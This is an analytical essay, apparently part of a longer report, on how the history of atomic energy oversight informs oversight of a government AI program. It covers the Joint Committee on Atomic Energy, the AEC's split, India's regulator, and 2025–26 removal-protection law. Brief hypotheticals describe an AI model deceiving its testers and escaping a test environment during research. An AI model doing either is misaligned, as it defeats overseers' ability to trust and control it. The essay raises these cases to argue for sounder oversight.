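The Joint Committee also had a wartime precedent. During the Manhattan Project, the government hid the project's funding in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four congressional committees approved it on behalf of the rest of Congress. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the Joint Committee in 1961, thought the drafters may have had this arrangement in mind when they designed the committee.

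### The commission and its advisers

Under the 1946 Act, the president nominated the five full-time commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. Five commissioners can argue with each other, and a dissenter has a vote and perhaps a place in the record. The Act also set up two committees to work alongside the commission, in addition to the one in Congress.

The president appointed nine civilians to the General Advisory Committee to advise on scientific and technical matters. Its first chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The Military Liaison Committee represented the War and Navy departments, and the commission had to consult it on military uses of atomic energy. If the liaison committee objected to something the commission did or failed to do, it could go to the secretaries of the two departments, either of whom could appeal to the president.

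The armed forces therefore had a formal right of appeal that the scientists lacked. If the commissioners ignored a warning from their scientific advisers, the Act did not require anyone to take it further. A state AI program could easily correct this by letting its technical advisers take a safety objection to the legislature's committee.

### The Joint Committee's powers

**Membership.** The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and at most five from each house could belong to the same party. Leaders usually picked senior people, and by custom some always came from the committees on the armed services and foreign relations. A seat did not count toward a senator's limit on committee assignments, so senators did not have to give up another post to take one. Members could serve for any length of time, and they stayed for many years, which gave them time to learn a difficult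 subject.

The Joint Committee had exclusive jurisdiction over bills that were mainly about atomic energy. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to the floor, and it sent both houses the same bill with identical reports. When the houses disagreed, members of the Joint Committee negotiated the settlement. The houses disagreed on only four of the annual bills between 1958 and 1977. The Congressional Research Service compared the committee to a single-chamber legislature inside a two-chamber one.

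**The right to know.** The Act required the US atomic commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. This was a much stronger right than that of an ordinary committee, which has to know enough to ask the right question. The commission had to volunteer the information, and because the duty was in a statute, it could not treat it as a mere request. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Department of Defense's atomic work and required every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested. The committee also insisted on hearing about decisions in advance, so that it could still change them.

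**Staff.** The committee averaged about 20 staff, while a law passed the same summer limited nearly all other standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. The committee could also set its own salaries, hire consultants and borrow people and facilities from the commission. Borrowed experts helped with technical questions, but they would later have to go back to work for the commission they had helped examine.

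**Power to classify.** The committee had access to Restricted Data that other committees could not see, and from 1954 it could also classify information it had produced itself. This power strengthened its position against the rest of Congress at least as much as it protected the country's secrets.

**Authorisation of spending.** The 1946 Act gave the commission permanent legal authority for its programs, so it needed Congress only for yearly funding. From 1954, Congress also required a separate law to authorise new buildings and land. It broadened this requirement in 1957, and in 1963 extended it to everything the commission did. The Joint Committee wrote those laws. From 1951, up to three of its senators could also join the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered the atomic budget. The House Appropriations Committee refused a similar arrangement, and observers said it regarded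 the Joint Committee as an irresponsible newcomer.

**The legislative veto.** From 1951 the commission had to submit any plan to share restricted atomic data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later extended this requirement to secrecy decisions about nuclear materials, long-term electricity contracts and certain payments to contractors. During the wait, Congress could block the plan without passing a law. The committee seldom needed to do so because the threat was usually enough. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not cancel executive decisions in this way.

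The committee's senators also held the confirmation hearings for nominees to the US atomic commission, so each commissioner had to satisfy them before taking office.

Together these powers would have been well suited to stopping a dangerous project. The committee could learn of a plan early, delay it, refuse to authorise construction and question the next chairman about it.

### What Senator Symington did not know

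Stuart Symington of Missouri had been on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years and was a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee. The military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the United States kept its nuclear weapons overseas. According to a 1973 *New York Times* account that the Congressional Research Service quoted, Symington got himself appointed to the Joint Committee to find out. He joined in 1971 and only then learned how many nuclear weapons the armed forces had, where they were and how the Pentagon bought them.

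His experience partly supports the case for a strong committee, because the right to be informed clearly worked for those who had it, but it also shows how little information reached everyone else. Armed Services was supposed to oversee the forces that would use these weapons, and Foreign Relations dealt with the countries where some of them were stored. Neither could do its job properly without basic facts that the Joint Committee had. If a state AI program told only one committee about its models, the committees on the armed forces, intelligence and labour might be just as ignorant of what those models could do.

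The close relations between the Joint Committee, the US atomic commission and the Pentagon also shocked Symington when he saw them from the inside. The influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, disturbed him most. Rickover's ships and submarines cost billions of dollars, and the committee's staff seemed to be allies of the people promoting them.

### An informed committee that wanted expansion

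Green and Rosenthal found that the committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began to urge a "willing but cautious" US atomic commission to expand its programs. From 1955 it pressed for faster work on civilian nuclear power. Another scholar recorded that people credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and with nearly all the progress in domestic nuclear power.

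So the Joint Committee generally wanted to go faster than the commission it oversaw, and for most of its history it did little to restrain the commission. From 1957 the committee used its spending bills to start projects the executive opposed, and it rejected budget ceilings that ruled out programs it wanted. In the early years it also defended the commission against critics elsewhere in Congress, particularly on the House Appropriations Committee.

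The 1946 Act directed the committee to study the "development, use, and control" of atomic energy, so its members could have given control as much attention as development. But Green and Rosenthal thought the essence of the committee was its "positive sense of mission", and its members agreed that the country needed more nuclear power. They probably asked many searching questions about delays and costs, but are much less likely to have often asked whether a reactor should exist at all.

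The committee could fight a chairman who withheld information. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the US atomic commission in 1953, was also President Eisenhower's personal adviser on atomic energy. He refused to give the committee certain information because he thought sharing it would compromise his confidential advice to the president. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition to him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. His successor, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the commission. McCone later worked with the committee even against the president's budget policies.

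This was a victory for the right to know, but it also brought the commission and its overseers closer together. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member of the Joint Committee, complained in 1960 that there was "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policy matters each body was supposed to decide. Joint decisions are a serious problem for accountability after an accident, because a committee that helped choose a reactor's design or timetable will not be eager to investigate whether the choice was reckless. In this case, no other committee had the information to do so.

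The rest of Congress was in a poor position to object. Both houses received a single bill that the committee and the executive had already agreed on, so members rarely had a choice between competing plans. Few of them knew or cared much about atomic energy. The committee was meant to keep secret work democratic, but Green and Rosenthal concluded that it was largely free from control by the Congress it served.

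A more sceptical committee might also have been weaker. Congress almost always followed the Joint Committee when its members were united, even against the administration, but a determined official could win when they disagreed. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chairman of the US atomic commission in 1973, reorganised its staff without asking the committee, which had always insisted on the final say over such changes. Some members were annoyed and others admired her for it, and she got her way. Much of the committee's strength came from its members' agreement, and they agreed largely because they all wanted nuclear power to grow. A committee overseeing an AI program would be better at noticing danger if it included doubters, but the program's director could then play its factions against each other.

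### Why Congress abolished the Joint Committee

As commercial reactors began operating, groups worried about their safety argued that the US atomic commission could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. By the early 1970s, some members of the Joint Committee shared these concerns. Members also disagreed over whether to turn the committee into a general energy committee, so it lost the unity that had made it strong.

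Other committees then began to take over the Joint Committee's work. In October 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee the task of reviewing civilian nuclear energy, including waste. The same autumn President Ford signed the law that split the US atomic commission in two, and the Joint Committee lost the agency it had long overseen. Critics in both parties said the committee listened only to the nuclear lobby and had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in a 38-page study.

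The Democratic majority in the House voted against the committee in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August. Newspapers described the January vote as a sign that liberals wanted slower nuclear development and more attention to public health and weapons proliferation.

The correction was slow. The committee had pressed for more nuclear power since the 1950s, and it lost its monopoly only when the public and other members of Congress had learned enough to challenge it. Reactors were easy to see, and people living near them could complain. A secret AI program might not attract such opposition until something had gone badly wrong.

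### What would-be imitators should consider

The 9/11 Commission, the independent inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, revived the idea in July 2004. It called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested either a joint committee modelled on the atomic one or separate House and Senate committees that would each control both policy and money. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman put both options into a bill. Neither the Senate's reorganisation of its committees that October nor the intelligence bills that the two houses passed adopted the joint committee.

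The Congressional Research Service gave several reasons for caution about copying the Joint Committee. The committee was not especially powerful at first and grew strong because of its members' personalities and the circumstances of the time. The executive often could not or would not resist it, but a modern president might. Different parties never controlled the House and Senate while the committee existed, so nobody knows how a joint committee with such powers would work in a divided Congress.

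The resolutions that created the House and Senate intelligence committees in the 1970s copied the words "fully and currently informed" exactly, so those committees had the same right on paper for nearly three decades before the 9/11 Commission judged their oversight so harshly. A legislature that wants to oversee an AI program needs both that wording and members who are willing to spend time on the subject and punish officials who hide things, as Anderson did with Strauss.

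The research service also warned of groupthink and of an "iron triangle", political scientists' term for a cosy alliance among an agency, the committee that oversees it and the industry that benefits. Such an alliance could easily form around a small committee that approves programs, influences their budgets, confirms their leaders and settles the final text of the law.

Defenders reply that the problem is serious enough to justify the risk. One committee can keep secrets better than ten, decide sooner and spare officials from repeating briefings. They can also argue that the committee's bias toward expansion came from its members, so new members could change it. This is partly right, since party leaders could appoint doubters, limit terms and let other committees see the files. But each change would take away some of the unity, experience or monopoly of information that made the old committee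 effective.

The Congressional Research Service suggested a milder version, in which separate House and Senate committees could meet as one body at certain times, such as for budget hearings. The two intelligence committees had already investigated the September 2001 attacks together. For AI, separate committees could hold a joint session before any unusually large training run. Keeping the committees separate would preserve two sets of staff and make it harder for one enthusiastic chairman to dominate.

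Some of the old powers would be much easier to restore than others.

| Old power | What a new committee on AI would need |
|---|---|
| Members from both houses | Agreement between the houses, even under different parties |
| Exclusive jurisdiction | Existing committees willing to give up their work on AI |
| Right to be "fully and currently informed" | Preferably a law, which could also bind the program's private contractors |
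| Large expert staff | Money, and people who can judge a model's test results |
| Power to classify | Legal authority and secure offices |
| Yearly authorisation | A law that makes each year's program depend on a new vote |
| Legislative veto | Not available since 1983; Congress can require notice and a delay but must pass a law to block the plan |

A compulsory 30-day delay would partly make up for the loss of the legislative veto by giving a committee time to question the program's staff. Congress might still fail to block a dangerous plan that most members oppose, because the president can veto a law that blocks it. But 30 days can matter a great deal in a field where models change every few months.

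### The proposals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 several senators and one large think tank called for a congressional committee on AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico announced on 28 September that he had asked the leaders of both parties for a bipartisan Senate select committee, a special panel outside the Senate's regular committees. He argued that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona made the same request and wanted the committee to begin with the next Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

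The Democrats won both houses in November, and the question became part of the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the new Senate majority. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men, asking the Senate to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep pace with AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails quickly (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

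A Senate select committee would restore the old Joint Committee's concentration on one subject, but in one house only. Senator Hickenlooper's version would not restore exclusive jurisdiction, since he wanted it to "complement the work of our other relevant committees". He did not specify a right to information, a staff size or a role in approving money. His letter also presented the committee as a way to show that Americans could trust the Democrats on AI. That may be good politics, but the committee would need both parties to believe its warnings, so it should probably not begin as one party's project.

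Van Hollen answered with a plan closer to the 1946 model. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he proposed a bipartisan joint committee and wanted existing committees to oversee the AI sector as well. This would bring back a committee with members from both houses, but again without exclusive jurisdiction. Symington would have approved of that part. The drawback is that a program's officials could give each committee only part of the information, unless the law specified which one they had to inform in full.

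The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, also favoured a body drawn from both houses. The think tank was worried about automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better ones. Hickenlooper's letter suggested that Congress consider banning AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. These proposals grew out of worry about AI, whereas the Joint Committee soon became a champion of the technology it oversaw. This early caution is an advantage, but it may not last. Members of a permanent committee could come to depend on the industry for information, campaign money and jobs in their states, and a state program would give them a national project to be proud of.

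The senators were mainly thinking about private companies. Van Hollen's plan included compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for developers. If the government built AGI itself, a committee could also use the old power to authorise the program's spending each year. Companies under contract would be harder to oversee, because the 1954 law required government agencies but not contractors to answer the Joint Committee's requests. A new law would have to name the labs as well.

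The new majority will have some power to demand information in any case. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, noted that Democrats would gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. Subpoenas are much more useful for investigating a known event than for discovering a failed safety test that nobody outside the lab has heard of. To learn of such a test, Congress would need a duty to report like the one in the 1946 Act.

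The committee would also need staff who could understand the reports. Moran (2026) argued in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild the in-house technology expertise it lost in 1995 under House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Of all the Joint Committee's advantages, a large staff is the easiest to restore and perhaps the most urgent, because a legislator who has nobody to read a 200-page safety evaluation learns little from receiving it.

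Others doubted that a committee should come first, or worried about how it would work. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wanted a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts to work out what government should do. She cited the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. That commission quickly produced a respected report, but it had less success in getting Congress to reorganise itself. Baird also wanted some measures immediately, including independent reviewers inside the labs, who could check far more than visiting legislators could.

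Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, objected to secrecy in the legislature itself. They had written to Schumer in June 2023 to support his effort at bipartisan AI legislation but protest his off-the-record meetings for senators, and they thought he made a serious mistake by doing so much of the work in private. Their criticism would apply even more strongly to a new committee modeled on the Joint Committee, which met largely in secret. A committee overseeing a state AI program would have to close some hearings, such as those on how someone could steal a model or use it to build weapons. It could still publish how many serious incidents the program had reported, how often the committee had asked for a delay and whether the program had agreed.

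## The case for separating the builder from the safety regulator

Supporters of separation argue that no agency can police a program by which its own success is judged. Legislators depend on whoever writes the safety report, and if the author works for the agency building the reactor or training the model, an honest warning can lose that agency money, time and prestige. Supporters would therefore have one agency build AGI and give another, with its own head, staff and budget, the power to inspect the work and stop it.

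A dual mandate can do harm even if everyone is honest. The agency must constantly decide how much caution is enough, and each precaution delays what it was founded to deliver. Suppose a model deceives its testers in three trials out of a thousand. Engineers who have promised the president a finished system by spring may sincerely decide that rate is low enough. A separate regulator gains nothing from an early finish and would share the blame for an accident, so it will probably ask for more tests. It may also ask for too many, which is the main objection to separating the two roles.

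### The accident studies of the US atomic commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors, and it required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history page, the regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry.

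The conflict soon affected how the US atomic commission handled estimates of a major accident. In 1957 Congress was preparing a law to limit the industry's liability, and the Joint Committee wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment building then failed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, gives Brookhaven's worst case as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The commission published these figures and added that experts put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

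Opponents of nuclear power quoted the study constantly, and refuting it became a priority for the commission. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Its results were much worse, simply because the new reactors were larger and would contain more radioactive material. The injury figures below and the update's damage figure come from the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

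| | Study of 1957 | Update of 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | Perhaps 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Released to the public | 1957 | 1973 |

The commission could still have reassured people by showing that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but it had no good way to do so. A contractor working from limited operating experience could say only that a major accident should happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, put each reactor's chance of a major accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The commission's regulatory staff thought the estimates were useless.

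The commission withheld the update. It had a respectable reason, since the update assumed that every safeguard would fail and gave a death toll without a probability, which can mislead people. But it had published the 1957 study, which did the same. The clearest difference was that the new death toll was more than ten times higher, at a time when the commission was promoting larger reactors. The commission refused requests for the update from opponents of nuclear power and from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, and released it in 1973 only after a lawyer threatened to sue.

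### The emergency cooling hearings

In 1966 the commission's advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment building. Until then, engineers had counted on the building to hold the radioactivity in even if everything else failed. Some advisers wanted stronger containment. General Electric, which made reactors, preferred to make the emergency cooling so reliable that nobody would have to plan for a meltdown.

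A commission task force endorsed the industry's solution. The commission's 1965 draft design rules had required the containment to survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The commission also moved research money from studying molten cores to testing the cooling systems. Safety now depended much more on emergency cooling, but small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that steam could keep the emergency water from reaching the core.

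The commission held public hearings on standards for these systems from January 1972 to July 1973, with about six months of sessions. Opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position, and Wellock writes that it looked like a zealous promoter without a commitment to safety. Some members of the Joint Committee began to talk of breaking up the commission.

The hearings led the commission to announce new requirements for emergency cooling in December 1973. They also forced its experts to defend their assumptions in front of hostile questioners, which experts in a secret AI program might never have to do. But the commission, which ran the hearings and made the final decision, had spent years telling the country that these reactors were safe.

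Another episode gives defenders of the dual mandate better evidence. In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability of a major accident. It did so partly for public relations. The general manager hoped the study would "bury" the Brookhaven figures, and James Ramey, an influential commissioner, joked that he would oppose it if it showed even one death.

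Rasmussen's team diagrammed how individual valves, pumps and power supplies could fail, then combined the chances of these failures to estimate the risk for the whole reactor. The draft of August 1974 predicted limited harm from most accidents, but estimated the overall chance of an accident at about one in 17,000, roughly 60 times the one in a million that officials had long assumed. It also traced most of the risk to small leaks, human mistakes and faults that disabled several systems together. Five years later, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania confirmed that these were serious weaknesses.

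So an agency that promotes a technology can discover unwelcome facts about it. But the study began only after outsiders had made the old position impossible to defend. A federal court had criticised the commission harshly in 1971, the new Environmental Protection Agency was pressing it to justify its claims, and the senator wanted his report.

### What Congress divided in 1974

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act split the US Atomic Energy Commission into two agencies, which opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration got most of the rest, including the national laboratories and the weapons plants, and became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977.

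Safety was only one reason for the split. The oil crisis had begun a year earlier, and Congress also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research into one agency. That helped the split pass, because members who cared little about reactor safety could vote for it as a way to get more energy. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) said that separating the regulator from the promoter had led the way to credible oversight. The agency has an interest in saying so, but other countries did copy the idea.

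When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, most of its laboratories went to the builder, so the NRC has often had to hire the Department of Energy's laboratories for research. An AI regulator could have the same problem with computing power, because it can hardly test a frontier model if the program owns all the suitable machines.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over commercial reactors but over very few of the government's own. The Department of Energy still supervises safety at most of its weapons sites. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to examine them, but the board can only make recommendations. A state AI program would look much more like a weapons laboratory than a commercial power station, so a government that copied the 1974 Act could end up with a strict regulator for private AI companies that had almost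 no authority over the state program.

### India's regulator

India had a chance to learn from the American split. In February 1981 a committee recommended a regulator with its own basis in law. The government created the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in November 1983, but did so by executive order, under a section of the 1962 atomic law that only let the government delegate powers to subordinates.

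The chairman of India's nuclear safety board reported to the chairman of the country's atomic commission, who also headed the department that built the reactors. The board could find hazards, as it did in a 1995 survey that the government withheld, but it had to report them to an official whom the findings embarrassed.

In 2012 the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), whose report on the Devas contract came out the same year, compared the board with the International Atomic Energy Agency's criteria for an independent regulator. The CAG's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012) found that it failed all of them:

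- The chairman's appointment ran for three years "or until further orders", so the government could remove him at any time.
- The department allocated the board's budget and handled its parliamentary business.
- The department had written all five sets of safety rules that the auditors examined. It said it always consulted the board.
- The highest fine for breaking the rules was 500 rupees, about $9 at the time, and the board could not impose even that.

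The auditors also found that the board had never produced the national safety policy its founding order required. It had missed 85 percent of the recommended inspections of industrial radiography and radiotherapy units, which can be very dangerous, and about 91 percent of the country's medical X-ray facilities had not registered with it. The dual mandate only partly explains these serious failures. The atomic department did not run most of those hospitals and factories and had little reason to protect them. More likely, the board lacked staff, money or energy, and a regulator with full legal independence could fail in the same way.

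The findings about nuclear power plants fit the case for separation better. Plant operators monitored their own workers' radiation exposure, and the board had no direct part in checking it. Operators also held emergency exercises at their plants, and the board read the reports but sent no one to watch. No plant had a plan for dismantling its reactors, even those that had run for 30 years, although the board had issued a manual on the subject 13 years earlier.

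Defenders of the board disputed the auditors' method. *CAG Appraisal of AERB* (2012), published by CAPS, a New Delhi defence think tank, objected to judging a regulator by "counting and accounting" and pointed out that nuclear safety in India did not rest on the board alone. Parthasarathy (2012), a former secretary of the board and not the critic Ashok Parthasarathi cited above, wrote that the auditor lacked technical expertise. They had a point, because a count of missed inspections does not show how safe a reactor is. But the auditors did not need technical expertise to see that the board's chairman worked for the man he regulated, and the department acknowledged their concerns.

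The most damaging evidence may be how slowly the department handled legislation that would reduce its own power. The Cabinet asked the department for new legislation in February 2000. The department's drafts went back and forth between ministries until it withdrew the proposal in September 2007. It took up the subject again in June 2010, two months after discarded radiation equipment from Delhi University had killed one person and injured others. A bill for a new regulator reached Parliament in September 2011 but never became law.

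### The law of December 2025

In December 2025, after a wait of more than 40 years, the SHANTI Act gave India's board a statutory basis. The Act also replaced the 1962 law and opened nuclear power to private companies. The government introduced the bill on 15 December, both houses had passed it by 18 December, and the president signed it on 20 December (Oak and Budhwar, 2026, *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*). The prospect of private and foreign investment probably did more than the auditors to secure the board's statutory basis, because an outside company will not want its competitor's boss to regulate it.

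On paper, the board has gone from a subordinate office to a regulator that can issue binding directions, suspend or cancel licences, impose penalties, search premises and seize evidence. According to *No Compromise on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in the government's magazine New India Samachar, the board can also shut an unsafe plant immediately. A facility that might expose people to radiation needs the board's safety authorisation as well as a licence from the central government, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains.

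But the law still gives the department's people a role in reviewing the board's decisions. A company that disagrees with a board order can ask a new Atomic Energy Redressal Advisory Council to review it. The chairman of India's atomic commission heads this council, and the director of the country's main atomic research centre is a member, according to *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI)*, a summary of the bill by SPM IAS Academy, a school for civil service candidates. Oak and Budhwar say the council reviews and advises rather than judges, and a dissatisfied party can go on to a tribunal and then to the Supreme Court, but the head of the builder still leads the first review of the regulator's orders.

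The central government also appoints the board's members, on the advice of a selection committee, for three-year terms that it can extend to six years. Members who hope for an extension therefore have a reason not to annoy the government. They must be eminent in nuclear science or energy, which again favours people from the atomic department. The Deccan Herald's *Can AERB power India's nuclear ambition* notes that the board has relied heavily on the department for staff and must now show that it can function independently.

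Exempting research from licensing would be especially dangerous in a law on AI. The nuclear law no longer requires a licence for research, development and design, except for sensitive activities reserved for the government, although researchers must still take adequate safety measures. This is fairly sensible for reactors, where the greatest danger comes from running a large plant. But an AI model can deceive its developers or break out of a test environment while it is still a research project, so a regulator that stepped in only when the product was ready could be too late.

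The government was still writing the detailed rules in 2026, when it opened them to public consultation (World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*). Those rules could considerably strengthen or weaken the board.

### The case for keeping them together

In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic praised the 1954 Act for putting nuclear technology under a single federal regulator while encouraging companies to develop it. They credited this framework with helping the United States lead in both civil and military uses, and recommended a similar one for AI in the competition with China. That regulator was the US atomic commission, which had a dual mandate. The published extract does not mention that Congress broke up the commission in 1974.

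The numbers seem at first to support critics of separation. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Of those it has authorised since 1978, only two have entered commercial operation, according to President Trump's May 2025 executive order on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A regulator that never builds anything gets no credit for cheap electricity but is blamed for accidents, and it can avoid that blame by asking for another study.

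But the NRC's caution is only one cause of the decline. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis, construction costs and interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors. The accident at Three Mile Island then frightened investors and the public. France is a better example for opponents of separation. It built nearly all its reactors before it created a fully independent nuclear regulator by law in 2006, and it has not had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. That suggests separation is not essential for safety, at least where the state has competent engineers and some luck.

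The argument from expertise is harder to answer, because the people who know most about a new technology are usually building it. The US atomic commission's own staff could be sharp critics. When General Electric claimed that the odds of one type of accident were less than one in 400 trillion, the commission's technical adviser Stephen Hanauer called the claim "nonsense." He could judge such claims partly because he worked alongside people who designed and tested reactors. An AI regulator that could not match the program's salaries or computing power might have to accept the program's figures.

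Yet Hanauer's example also counts against the dual mandate. Expertise inside the agency exposed a bad number, but the dispute over that type of accident stayed unresolved for another 15 years. A government could keep the builder and the regulator separate and still get much of the benefit of shared expertise by moving experts between them, barring those experts from inspecting their own recent work, and guaranteeing the regulator access to the program's models, logs and computers.

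Speed remains a problem. The NRC often took years to decide on a reactor application, which would be far too slow for AI models. An AI regulator would probably need inspectors who work inside the program from the start and can decide within days. But inspectors who work alongside developers for years may come to think like them, so the regulator would also have to rotate its inspectors.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since May 2025

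The United States has recently moved partly back towards the older arrangement. Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. It also directed the agency to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and to weigh the benefits of nuclear power along with safety. A companion order had the Department of Energy approve some privately built test reactors, with the aim of starting at least three by 4 July 2026. The department, which promotes nuclear power, would also judge the safety of those reactors.

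In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause and contrary to existing law. When government funding lapsed that autumn, the NRC stopped normal operations but continued critical health and safety work and essential work under the executive order, according to a notice on its website. The White House had evidently made speed a priority comparable to safety.

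Supporters of the orders say that the NRC ignored the harm from not building reactors, including deaths from burning coal instead. This is a serious argument, and both parties in Congress had already backed a 2024 law pushing the agency to work faster. Critics such as Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the orders would weaken independent oversight and endanger the public. A deadline can improve a slow agency, but a fixed deadline and the threat of dismissal together give a commissioner good reason to approve a design with unanswered questions.

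The 1974 law still keeps the builder and the regulator in separate agencies, but a president changed the regulator's priorities without repealing it. This matters to AI even if no accident follows.

### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress had tried to prevent this by protecting NRC members from removal. They serve fixed terms, and under the 1974 Act the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Many American commissions had the same rule. Its legal basis was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld it for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices.

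The U.S. Supreme Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who use it on his behalf.

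Roberts reasoned that if a president cannot remove an official, voters cannot fairly blame the president for what that official does. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". This argument has some force for a state AI program, because a president who controls both the builder and the regulator could hardly claim after a disaster that someone else had been in charge.

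But clear blame after a failure is a poor substitute for an inspector who can refuse permission beforehand. The president would oversee both the builder and the regulator, so the conflict of interest that Congress removed from the US atomic commission would return one level higher. India's board had almost the same problem, because the chairman of the atomic commission oversaw both the board and the builder.

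The ruling has limits. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. It left open whether certain special courts can keep their protection, and whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom an agency head appoints. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that Congress probably can no longer give removal protection to members of commissions that use executive power, which includes writing binding rules, ruling on violations and suing in the government's name.

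Congress might still be able to protect members of an agency with no executive power from removal by the president, such as a body that only studied the program's models and published its findings. The same people would probably lose that protection if Congress gave them authority to halt a training run. Congress could also put the inspectors in the legislative branch, as it does with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. They would then be fairly safe from the president but unable to order a halt.

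Congress can still make an agency's procedures harder to bypass. It can require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. The Congressional Research Service warned that such rules can also leave an agency unable to act. For AI, their effect depends on whether the program may proceed when the regulator does nothing. Suppose the program needs approval from four of five commissioners to train a larger model. A president who dismisses the doubters then gains nothing until the Senate confirms their successors. But if the program may go ahead unless four commissioners object, the same dismissals remove the obstacle at once.

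### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, tried to design a regulator for this new legal situation. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), published in September, contains 16 brief notes that he called preliminary, incomplete and tentative. He wanted a commission of about five members with a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single administrator. He thought there was a good argument for making it independent of the president but doubted that Congress still could. The president might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce this promise, but breaking it would at least attract attention.

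His commission could investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, write rules and fine offenders. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. He was unsure whether it should license AI systems. The emergency power comes closest to stop authority in his sketch, and he wanted Congress to spell it out so that the commission would not have to argue about its powers during a crisis.

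Independence in American law can still come from several sources besides removal protection, though Sunstein's notes cover only some of them.

| Source of independence | In Sunstein's notes | What it can do after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
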